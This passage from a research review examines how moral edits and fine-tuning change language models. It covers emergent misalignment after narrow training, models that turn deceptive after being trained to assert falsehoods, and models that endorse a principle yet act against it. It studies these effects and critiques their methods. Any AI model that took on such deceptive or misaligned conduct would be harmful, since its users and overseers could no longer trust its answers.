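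Larger gaps might reflect the starting scores. If the unedited model scored 80% on justice and 60% on deontology, giving the same answer to every question would lower its score by 30 points on justice but only 10 on deontology. The questions also differ in form. Virtue items in ETHICS ask whether a character trait fits someone's behavior, while deontology items ask whether an excuse or a duty is reasonable. Huang and colleagues discuss this comparison in terms of efficacy, so the ranking may show how easily edits changed the targeted judgments rather than how far they spread to other cases. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that models store duties more robustly than virtues.

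### In-context edits and social pressure

Huang and colleagues used in-context editing on proprietary models, whose weights outsiders can't change, and tested them with open-ended questions about clear-cut scenarios. Benevolent edits succeeded significantly more often than harmful ones. Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted harmful edits better than the older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, and models built for extended reasoning were especially resistant. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between benevolent and harmful edits partly to alignment training, which makes models less likely to follow unethical instructions.

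Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, seem to find the opposite. They asked nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, each with two options. They repeated each question with a "nudge", a statement that experts or most people favor one option, with no reason given. A helpful nudge favored the option that the dataset labels correct, and a misleading one favored the other. With three strengths of nudge and three styles of prompt, this came to 972,000 answers.

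They calculated two rates. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after a misleading nudge. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after a helpful one. The ratio A = BCR/HCR is above 1 if the model accepts correction more readily than corruption. For strong nudges, the averages were:

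| Questions | Initial accuracy | HCR | BCR | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

(A is the average of the nine models' own ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the average rates.)

Kim and Flanigan call the moral result directional blindness because the models gave in to good and bad pressure equally often. Asking the models to reason before answering raised both moral rates to about 51%. Telling them to ignore outside consensus lowered HCR to 16.3% and BCR to 17.2%. Neither instruction changed A by a statistically significant amount.

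The initial accuracy of 50.3% undermines this interpretation. If a model's initial answers are unrelated to the labels, its correct and incorrect answers are in effect two random samples of the same answers. The nudge contradicts the model's initial answer in both samples, so the two rates should be about equal, and A should be near 1, however well the model can tell sound moral advice from unsound.

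The chance-level accuracy is suspicious, because many ETHICS scenarios are plain cases that people find easy, yet GPT-4o scored 48.6%. The labels may have been mismatched when the items became A-or-B questions, or the models may have chosen by position. Kim and Flanigan made A correct for half the items, so a model that always chose A would score 50%. They repeated the analysis on answers that models gave with over 90% probability, and on items where at least seven of the nine models agreed. Misleading nudges still changed moral answers more often than factual ones. But models that shared a preference for A would also be confident and agree with each other, so these checks don't rule out choice by position.

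Even taken at face value, the results need not conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, because the two studies count different things. Efficacy is the share of answers that match the target, whereas Kim and Flanigan count only answers that changed. Suppose a model already gives the good answer in 95 of 100 clear cases, and edits that contradict its answer succeed 40% of the time, whether they are benevolent or harmful. Efficacy would be 97% for benevolent edits (95 + 0.4 × 5 = 97 cases) and 43% for harmful ones (5 + 0.4 × 95 = 43 cases), even though the model's answers were equally easy to change in either direction.

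This calculation can't explain why newer models resisted harmful edits better than older ones, unless the older ones began with much worse answers. Safety training may well explain the difference. It would have less effect in Kim and Flanigan's experiment, because choosing the wrong letter for an everyday scenario rarely looks like a harmful request. Their models were also mostly smaller, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, and susceptibility varied widely. GPT-4o switched away from 13.1% of its correct moral answers, compared with 68.2% for GPT-4o mini.

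### Spread from narrow training

Fine-tuning experiments provide stronger evidence that a narrow change can spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the best-known one, by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

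Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define it as an increase in misaligned behavior outside the training topic, caused by fine-tuning and not by a loss of ability. They tested eight open models on 13 training datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with benign answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the misalignment came from the content of the answers, not from fine-tuning itself or the format of the prompts.

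BehaviorBench would benefit from a similar control. A researcher could use the same method and prompt to edit the model toward the verdict it already gives on a scenario. If moral accuracy still changed, the editing procedure would be the cause. If accuracy changed only when the edit reversed the verdict, a bias toward the new answer word would remain possible, but general damage to the model would be less likely.

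Nadaf describes two accounts of why narrow training spreads. On the inference account, bad answers are evidence about who wrote them, so the model shifts toward imitating a careless or malicious author, which affects its answers on every topic. On the accumulation account, the spread is a by-product of training, because some weights that help with the narrow task also influence unrelated answers. The security course result favors the inference account, since the code was the same and only the apparent intention differed. But the expected difference did not appear in Nadaf's own experiments with a 14-billion-weight model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version.

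On the inference account, the effect of a moral edit depends on what sort of person the model infers would give the new verdict. A compassionate person might say it is permissible to break a promise in order to help an injured stranger, but so might someone who takes promises lightly. A model that inferred compassion might become more willing to help people in other cases, while one that inferred carelessness about promises might start excusing broken promises generally. However, emergent misalignment arises from far more data than a single edit provides, so one verdict may be too little evidence to have either effect.

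### Training on a few dozen attitudes

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, obtained wide effects from much less data. The Dark Triad is three personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these traits. Each training example paired a statement with the highest-scoring answer, such as "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement". The Machiavellian set had only 36 items, and the sets had about 140 in total.

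They then gave the models 20 dilemmas in which someone could harm another person. In ten congruent dilemmas, the harm is wrong under both deontology and utilitarianism. In the other ten, which are incongruent, the harm breaks a moral rule but leads to a better outcome.

| Training | Endorsed harm, congruent | Endorsed harm, incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| All three traits | 44.3% | 71.9% |
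| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% |

After training on all three traits, endorsement of harm rose by about 22 percentage points in both kinds of dilemma. A model that had simply become more utilitarian would have changed much more on the incongruent dilemmas.

The method behind these dilemmas, process dissociation, makes this more exact. Let U be the probability that an answer follows overall welfare, and D the probability that it follows a rule against harm when welfare does not decide it. Then:

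- rejection of harm in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U)D
- rejection of harm in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. The untrained models rejected harm 77.7% and 50.4% of the time, so U is 0.27 and D is 0.504/0.727 = 0.69. For models trained on all three traits, the rates were 55.7% and 28.1%, so U is 0.28 and D is 0.39. On these averages, concern for welfare (U) barely changed, while reluctance to harm (D) fell by nearly half.

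Two of the three explanations of wide shifts fit this result poorly. A bias toward the word "agree" is unlikely because half the training answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree". General damage is a poor fit because other models, which Lulla and colleagues trained on the same statements with the opposite answers, scored lower than untrained models on a separate Dark Triad questionnaire. However, endorsing harm always meant saying that someone should take the proposed action, so a general preference for acting would lower D just as a loss of moral scruple would. Dilemmas in which the harm comes from doing nothing would show which had changed.

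The effect also varied widely among the models trained on all three traits, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points for congruent dilemmas, about as large as the average increase. The training statements were general attitudes toward other people, and verdicts on cases might be expected to follow from such attitudes. An edit to one case has to spread from that case to a wider attitude, so the Dark Triad results show only that a small amount of moral training can spread.

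### Training a model against what it believes

A change can have harmful side effects even if its content is harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong trivia answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

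The more wrong the training answers were, the more often the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When the training answers were about mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level of error to over 60% at the most extreme. In every subject, misalignment correlated with how improbable the training answers were under the original model. After training, the models gave wrong answers to open questions but still tended to choose the true ones in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency between what a model writes and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment.

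Very wrong answers are also more absurd, which suggests a simpler explanation. Someone who calmly says that the Eiffel Tower floats in the sea is presumably lying or joking, and on the inference account, the model could become deceptive by imitating that sort of author.

A second experiment, which is closer to model editing, partly addresses this. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the model knew well and trained it to assert a false version of each, one fact per model. They generated the training answers in two ways. For the instructed version, they told a model to assert the false claim and never admit it was false. For the immersive version, they gave it a coherent story in which the claim was true. They removed the instructions and stories before training, so only questions and answers remained.

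Both versions taught the model to state the false fact, but the immersive one caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from the models' activations which statements they still treated as true. In the instructed version, misalignment was highest where the probe still scored the true fact above the false one. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions, apparently with one exceptional fact left out, and 0.77 on another. Safety filters flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, so screening the training text would not have revealed the problem.

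Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only twelve facts, and the two versions differed in wording as well as in how fully the model treated them as true. They used only LoRA, on Qwen and Gemma models, with many training examples for each fact. ROME makes a single computed change, so it may behave differently.

### Reversing a verdict the model already holds

None of these experiments reversed a firmly held moral verdict and then measured the side effects. If moral verdicts behave like facts, though, the risk of side effects should depend on how firmly the model holds the old verdict. Many models are probably close to undecided about breaking a promise to help a stranger, so an edit to "permissible" would contradict far less than an edit that made a model approve of stealing a stranger's wallet. Even a well-meant edit that corrects a bad verdict might cause side effects if the model held the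 old verdict firmly and learned only to recite the new one.

For facts, the remedy was a story in which the new claim is true. This is harder for verdicts, because a story in which taking the wallet is fine changes the morally relevant facts. If the owner has offered the wallet to anyone who needs money, for example, the model would learn a sensible verdict about a different case and could still condemn the original theft. To change the verdict without changing the facts, an editor has to give reasons for the new verdict. There are good reasons to help the injured stranger but few to steal the wallet.

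Edits toward strictness would help separate these explanations. A researcher could train a model to say that harmless acts, such as drinking tea or whistling in the street, are wrong. If the model learned a moral lesson, it should become stricter about other acts. If it acquired a word bias, it should say "wrong" more often but choose the same options as before when it answers with neutral letters. If the cause is training the model to contradict its beliefs, it should become more deceptive and hostile on unrelated questions, even though it was trained only on strict answers.

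## Whether a model learns the principle behind the cases

A model may give the right verdicts on many different cases without learning what makes those verdicts right. Suppose someone trains a model on 200 cases in which a person breaks a promise. In 100 of them the person does so to help someone injured, and the answer is "permissible". In the other 100 the reason is trivial, and the answer is "wrong". The model could learn any of the following.

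| What the model learns | How it behaves | Test that tells it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | It gets the 200 training cases right | |
| A surface pattern | It says "permissible" whenever the text mentions an injury | New cases of the same kind |
| A principle it applies | It says "permissible" when breaking the promise prevents serious harm | Cases where pattern and principle disagree, such as an injured person whom an ambulance crew is already treating, or an unhurt child lost in the snow |
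| A principle it can also state | It also gives this rule when asked | Asking for the rule and checking that it predicts the model's verdicts |

A model can also state a principle without applying it, so the last test has to compare the stated principle with the model's judgments.

One edited verdict is compatible with many principles, so experiments on this question use hundreds of training examples or more. In most of them, researchers produced the training answers from a known rule and can work out what it implies for other cases. Even a particularist, who denies that sound moral judgment depends on principles, can ask whether a model has learned the rule.

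### Training on choices

Several researchers have tried to teach models moral principles through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In one version, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

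In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues (2024) had a model play this game repeatedly and gave it moral rewards. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. An and Du (2026) report in *MoralReason* that Tennant's team designed separate rewards for different frameworks, including utilitarianism and deontology, and that the trained model carried its framework over to similar games. An and Du doubt that this proves much, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game.

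*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that such training can encourage cooperation but may also make a model easier to exploit. The model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens, or it may have learned a utilitarian rule, which can also recommend cooperating with a defector. In the version above, cooperating with a defector gives the two players 124 points in total, while defecting gives them 76. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a game in which cooperating lowers the total.

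Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices that they computed from a utility function, a formula that scores each strategy. In their version of the game, the second player sees the first player's move, and each player is equally likely to go first. A strategy x specifies what to do when moving first, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. Its score is

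u(x) = (1 − κ) V(x, ŷ) + κ V(x, x),

where V(x, y) is the average payoff from playing x against someone who plays y, and ŷ is how the player expects others to behave. The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the player would get if everyone used the same strategy, which reflects Kant's idea that one should act only on rules that everyone could follow. When κ is 0, the player is purely self-interested, a type that economists call *homo economicus*. When κ is higher, the player is *homo moralis*. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for the moral type.

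ŷ is based on the behavior of people in an earlier experiment, where 33% cooperated when moving first, 28% returned cooperation, and 11% cooperated after a defection. The comparison of two strategies below uses payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34, which come from one of the training examples.

| Strategy | V(x, ŷ) | V(x, x) | Score, κ = 0 | Score, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first; when second, copy the other player | 49.7 | 81 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
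| Cooperate first; when second, always defect | 51.2 | 62 | 51.2 | 56.6 |

*Homo economicus* therefore takes advantage of a player who has cooperated, while *homo moralis* returns the cooperation.

Each type had 400 training examples with different payoffs, and every answer included the calculation. For 80% of the examples, Lu and colleagues chose payoffs where the type's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as a pure altruist, so a model could not get these right just by choosing the kind option.

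They then tested both fine-tuned models on the same game with six sets of payoffs, and on two games that were not in the training data. In the trust game, one player can give money to another. The amount then increases, and the second player returns part of it or keeps it all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves each player with 10 points.

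| Second player's choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested model | Moral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation (prisoner's dilemma) | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money (trust game) | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts the offer (ultimatum game) | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

(First moves reveal little, because all three models made the cooperative one at least 90% of the time with every set of payoffs.)

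The moral model returned cooperation 89% of the time on average, but the best evidence that it had learned a principle is how that rate varied with the payoffs. With five of the six sets of payoffs, two players who cooperate do better on average than a pair in which one exploits the other. With the sixth they do worse, getting 45 points each against an average of 50, so *homo moralis* should not return cooperation. The moral model returned it 32% of the time with those payoffs and 100% of the time with the other five, a larger difference than a habit of cooperating would produce. Before training, GPT-4o had returned it 90% of the time with those payoffs and at least 98% with the others.

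By contrast, training on the rule moved both models further from what the rule implies in the ultimatum game, which was new to them. Even the worst offer gives the second player 15 points, compared with 10 for rejecting it, so neither utility function gives any reason to reject. But when the proposed split was 85 to 15, the self-interested model never accepted and the moral model accepted 2% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4o.

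Lu and colleagues also estimated the value of κ that best fits each model's choices. It was 0.05 for GPT-4o. For the moral model it was 0.41, fairly close to the intended 0.5, but for the self-interested model it was 0.17 rather than the intended 0.

The last test covered a different subject, using Moral Machine dilemmas that ask whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Both fine-tuned models approved of saving more people, but they differed on whether they would buy such a car. The self-interested model became less willing when family members were on board, while the moral model's answer did not depend on who the passengers were. GPT-4o consistently put others ahead of itself.

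The moral model's answers fit the reasoning of someone who asks what would happen if everyone did the same, but they also fit a general habit of treating people alike. Lu and colleagues' training prompts described the agent's identity and goals, so the model may have learned to play a certain kind of person. Some of their other results suggest that training changed more than the intended principle. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o much better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and improved its scores on a test of social bias, although neither utility function concerns jailbreaks or stereotypes.

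### Training on reasoning

An and Du rewarded a model's reasoning as well as its choices. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through the 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice using utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Its chosen action under each framework became that framework's label. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two labels are not to. An and Du kept the 171 scenarios on which the frameworks disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

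The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base for each framework. Each copy wrote four answers to a scenario, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer gained 3 points for choosing the framework's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 for being unclear. It also gained 0.3 points for each of the framework's keywords it used, up to 2 points. The test prompts didn't mention any framework.

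The alignment score for a framework f is

score(f) = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ), summed over all three frameworks g,

where s_f is the share of scenarios in which the model chose that framework's action. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue score began at 0.586 and did not improve.

The constant τ controls how much the formula magnifies differences between frameworks, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that 96.4% of the choices were utilitarian. If τ were 0.1, a model that chose the utilitarian action 70% of the time, the virtuous one 32% and the deontological one 28% would score 0.964. An and Du also reported each model's best score during training, measured on the test scenarios themselves, which favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

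A preference for the action in one position, first or second, might explain much of the improvement. In the evaluation set, the first action is the utilitarian choice in 58.5% of scenarios and the deontological choice in 74.7%. The difference must come entirely from scenarios where the frameworks disagree, which make up about a quarter of the full dataset. If they make up a quarter of the evaluation set too, the second action must be the utilitarian one in at least 64% of the disagreements. A model that always chose the second action would then get a utilitarian score of about 0.99 with τ at 0.1, without understanding utilitarianism. Testing every scenario with the options in both orders would settle whether position explains the improvement.

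The keyword reward also makes the model's explanations less informative, because a model that has earned points for writing "duty" may write it even when duty played no part in its choice. An and Du set the cap low enough that keywords can't make up for choosing the wrong action. A wrong answer full of keywords earns 1 point, while a right answer with none earns 3. Without a comparison model trained only on choices, we can't tell whether rewarding the reasoning helped.

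Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B on descriptions of everyday situations from two collections, Social Chemistry 101 and MIC. Some models learned to give a judgment straight away. Others learned to first name the moral foundation at stake (a broad concern such as fairness or authority) or write a rule of thumb such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs." The table shows how closely the wording of the final judgments matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

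| What the model writes before its judgment | Social Chemistry 101 | MIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| Moral foundation | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| Both | 0.463 | 0.306 |

Naming the foundation helped on both collections, and adding a rule of thumb gave no further improvement. On MIC, a rule of thumb alone made the match slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the rules are much longer than the judgments. However, these scores measure shared words. The answer "You should not" would score 0.8 against the reference "You should", so part of the gain could come from learning how the reference answers are usually phrased.

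Liu and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model succeeds on a new case mainly when it has seen a similar one in training. They trained BERT, a small older language model, to sort situations by moral foundation. Its accuracy on new situations from Social Chemistry 101 did not improve as the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 210,000, and on MIC it improved only slightly. It kept improving when the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They attribute the weaker results on moral foundations to how little two situations with the same foundation can have in common. For example, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding one's marijuana use from one's mother both count as violations of authority.

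Inconsistent labels are another possible explanation. In that example, many people would call the first act cruel before they called it a violation of authority. If the labels are inconsistent, more data won't help much. Liu and colleagues reply that the task can't be too difficult, because BERT learned some of its training labels almost perfectly, but a neural network can also memorize arbitrary labels.

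### Training on stated principles

One can also tell the model the principle. Lu and colleagues tried this with unmodified GPT-4o, using a prompt that described the model either as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest with the question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. It kept cooperating at high rates under both descriptions, and the payoffs had little effect on its choices. But the answer format allowed at most 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning.

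In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) put the principle into training documents instead. In midtraining, developers continue a base model's training on ordinary prose before they teach it to follow instructions and do particular tasks. The task in this study was to choose which of five ships to send on a trading voyage. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who obey a charter with seven clauses, others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and a control group on unrelated text.

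In the main experiment, the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. Such examples can't show which principle is right, just as the edited promise verdict can't show whether promises matter less or emergencies matter more. When the two principles later favored different ships, models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. A researcher could do the same with the promise case by training one model on documents explaining that promises matter less and another on documents explaining that emergencies matter more, then training both on the same verdicts and asking them about the lonely neighbor and the borrowed car.

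This effect was easy to undo. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents, charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit choices fell from 92% to 46% in the second. They see this as a sign that midtraining is fragile. But a sensible learner might also change as the first model did, because after the replacement, profit explained all of the examples and the charter only 98% of them.

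More troublingly, the first model went on describing and endorsing the charter about as often as before, but mostly no longer applied its principle. Something similar happened when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the task to a model that reasons before it answers. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable ship.

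In another experiment, the examples clearly favored the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. The other two appeared only in the documents. All the models learned to follow the five clauses, including the control models, which had not been trained on documents about the charter. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after midtraining, compared with 19% for its control. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Picking one of the five ships at random would be right 20% of the time.

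Many of the documents described dispatchers acting on these two clauses, so the models may have learned from examples after all. Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with an equal amount of general description and found that the gains shrank "by a factor of 0.73" in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma. If this means the gains were cut by 73% and 35%, they fell from 34 and 11 percentage points to about 9 and 7. If it means 73% and 35% of the gains remained, they fell to about 25 and 4. On either reading, the models learned less when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

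Someone who trains a model on one principle may also change how it applies others. To measure this, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and tested every trained model on all 66. The test had 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the base model's average score for acting on value v₂, from 0 to 1, and a′ the score after training on value v₁. The transfer from v₁ to v₂ is

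- G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a), if a′ is at least a;
- G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a, if a′ is lower.

For instance, if training on honesty raised the score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, it would close half of the remaining gap to 1, and G would be 0.5. If the score fell to 0.3, G would be −0.5. The results form a 49 × 66 matrix, with a row for each trained value and a column for each tested one.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix without doing the training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely helped, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (1 would mean a perfect match in order). Similarity between the model's activations when it acted on each value had a correlation of 0.45. No similarity measure could exceed about 0.89, because it gives a pair of values the same score in both directions, while transfer depends on the direction.

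The meaning of a value may still matter despite the low figure for descriptions, which comes from a single text encoder. That encoder did considerably better when it compared examples of each value in action. But an editor who reads two principles and judges them unrelated could easily be wrong about whether training on one will affect the other. Even the best method left most of the variation unexplained.

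Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether training on a narrow topic would carry over to a whole ethical framework. Such transfer would be the benign counterpart of emergent misalignment. They wrote four constitutions, for consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), deontology, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. A large model used each constitution to criticize and rewrite answers to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Before this fine-tuning, the model had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the requests on a standard safety test.

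The rate fell to between 4.4% and 15.8%, depending on the constitution, when the 500 rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm, and to between 18.5% and 35.8% when they covered only harassment. Training on harassment also reduced the rate of harmful answers about chemical and biological weapons from 97.6% to between 31.9% and 44.3%, even though Del Pinal and colleagues had removed that topic from the training data. But all four constitutions recommend refusing such requests, so a model could do well here by learning to refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

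Del Pinal and colleagues looked for the frameworks themselves by asking the models whether they would endorse ethical statements. The table shows the results for models trained on harassment requests.

| Constitution used in training | Agrees with deontology | Agrees with utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 61% |
| Deontological | 96% | 35% |
| Consequentialist | 32% | 84% |

These are large shifts, and Del Pinal and colleagues take them as evidence that narrow training can bring out a distinctive ethical character. The training answers suggest a simpler explanation. Those based on the deontological constitution included a refusal to help ruin a coworker's reputation, on the grounds that the rightness of an act depends on moral norms and not on good outcomes. One of the test statements is about duties that hold "regardless of the consequences". The topic changed from office gossip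 to ethical theory, but the required answer was almost a rewording of the training text.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. One statement recommended developing virtues such as courage and patience, and the consequentialist model answered yes, giving as its reason that virtues lead to good results. The language model that scored the answers recorded this as not agreeing with virtue ethics. It scored the reasons as well as the answers, so a model could seem committed to a framework largely because it had learned to use that framework's terms.

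### How far the tests are from the training

A test is more convincing if it differs from the training data and if a familiar type of answer would fail it. The main tests compare as follows.

| Test | What differed from training | What stayed the same | A simpler way to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | The payoffs | The game | None obvious for the sixth set of payoffs |
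| Lu and colleagues, Moral Machine | The subject and the kind of question | Possibly the character the model plays | Treat everyone alike |
| An and Du, new scenarios | The scenarios | The dataset, the source of the labels and the format | Choose the second option |
| Baines and colleagues, omitted clauses | Two clauses had no worked examples | The task, and documents that state the clauses | Copy the dispatchers in the documents |
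| Del Pinal and colleagues, ethical statements | The topic and the kind of question | The framework's vocabulary | Repeat the framework's slogans |

The clearest sign that a model applied a principle comes from the prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs, the test closest to the training data. The same models gave wrong answers in the ultimatum game, even though the principle still gave a definite answer there. A model could pass the tests furthest from training with a general attitude or a familiar phrase.

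These studies can't show whether choices, reasoning or stated principles teach a principle best, because no two of them taught the same principle to the same model and used the same test. In the charter experiment, which allows a partial comparison, worked examples taught the five clauses they covered even to models that had never read the charter, while documents alone only partly taught the other two. An edit that supplies a verdict and a reason, but no further cases, might work no better than documents alone.

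For a harder test, researchers could give Del Pinal and colleagues' deontological and consequentialist models the 171 scenarios from An and Du, in which the frameworks disagree about what to do. The models have learned only from refusals of harmful requests. If the consequentialist model chose to kill the wounded soldier and the deontological model refused, regardless of which option came first, slogans about duty and outcomes would not be enough to explain the difference.

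## Where moral judgment lies in the model, and what steering it does

An edit to the promise case carries over to the colleague case only if it changes something that both verdicts depend on. ROME changes what the model retrieves for one described act, and the change often doesn't carry over even to a rewording of that description. If models computed moral verdicts in one identifiable place, an edit there might change related verdicts together.

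Ripa and Davies suggest that models may store moral judgments more diffusely than facts, which would make it hard to find where a judgment is stored. Their benchmark seems to support this, since LoRA's edits carried over best to reworded actions. LoRA usually adds its matrices to many layers, while ROME and their version of fine-tuning each change one preset layer.

However, these methods differ in how much they change as well as where. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 × 1,600 entries, or about 10 million. ROME adds the product of two vectors to it, so 8,000 numbers determine the change. Fine-tuning the same matrix can adjust all 10 million entries separately. LoRA falls in between; for example, adapters of rank 8 on one attention matrix (1,600 × 4,800) in each of the 48 layers would have 8 × (1,600 + 4,800) × 48, or about 2.5 million, trainable numbers. Any of these differences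 could explain LoRA's lead. Single-layer fine-tuning also did poorly on the exact prompt, so its low scores on rewordings are weak evidence of where judgments are.

One result counts against the diffuse-storage explanation. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers, yet it did no better than ROME on reworded actions, although inserting 300 edits at once may have hurt its performance. A fairer test would train equally large adapters in one layer and in all layers until both made the new judgment equally probable on the exact prompt, then compare their locality and their results on rewordings. Even a clear difference would only show where edits work well, not where the judgment is stored, because training the last layer alone could probably make a model write "permissible" whatever the earlier layers had computed.

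### What a linear probe can show

Researchers often look for moral judgment directly by training a linear probe on a model's activations, which leaves the model itself unchanged. If h is the list of activations at some layer, training finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for one kind of text and negative for another. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

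In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on three open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each probe learned to tell sentences about its foundation from matched neutral sentences. The average cosine between the six probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts, so the models represent the foundations separately but with some overlap. Moving the activations one unit along the care direction would change the fairness score by roughly a quarter of a unit.

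Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The direction for a dilemma lay mostly outside the plane of its two foundations, though the part inside was 2.7 times as large as for mismatched foundations. If the promise case is similar, adjusting the directions for loyalty and care would miss most of what the model represents about the conflict between them.

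In the smaller models, each of these probes had 2,049 parameters but only 64 training sentences, few enough for it to fit even arbitrary labels, and only eight pairs per foundation for testing. Reblitz-Richardson checked how much the directions changed when the training pairs were resampled, and acknowledges that the overlap could reflect emotional charge rather than morality. The probes also distinguish moral text from neutral text, which isn't the same as distinguishing right from wrong.

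In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such directions carry over to a different kind of text, using 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. To build each foundation's direction, they averaged the activations for short scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for other foundations or for breaches of social convention. They then measured how far Reddit posts, which people had labeled by foundation, lay along each direction. The directions also separated the labeled posts, in a pattern that Yu and colleagues found consistent with human judgments.

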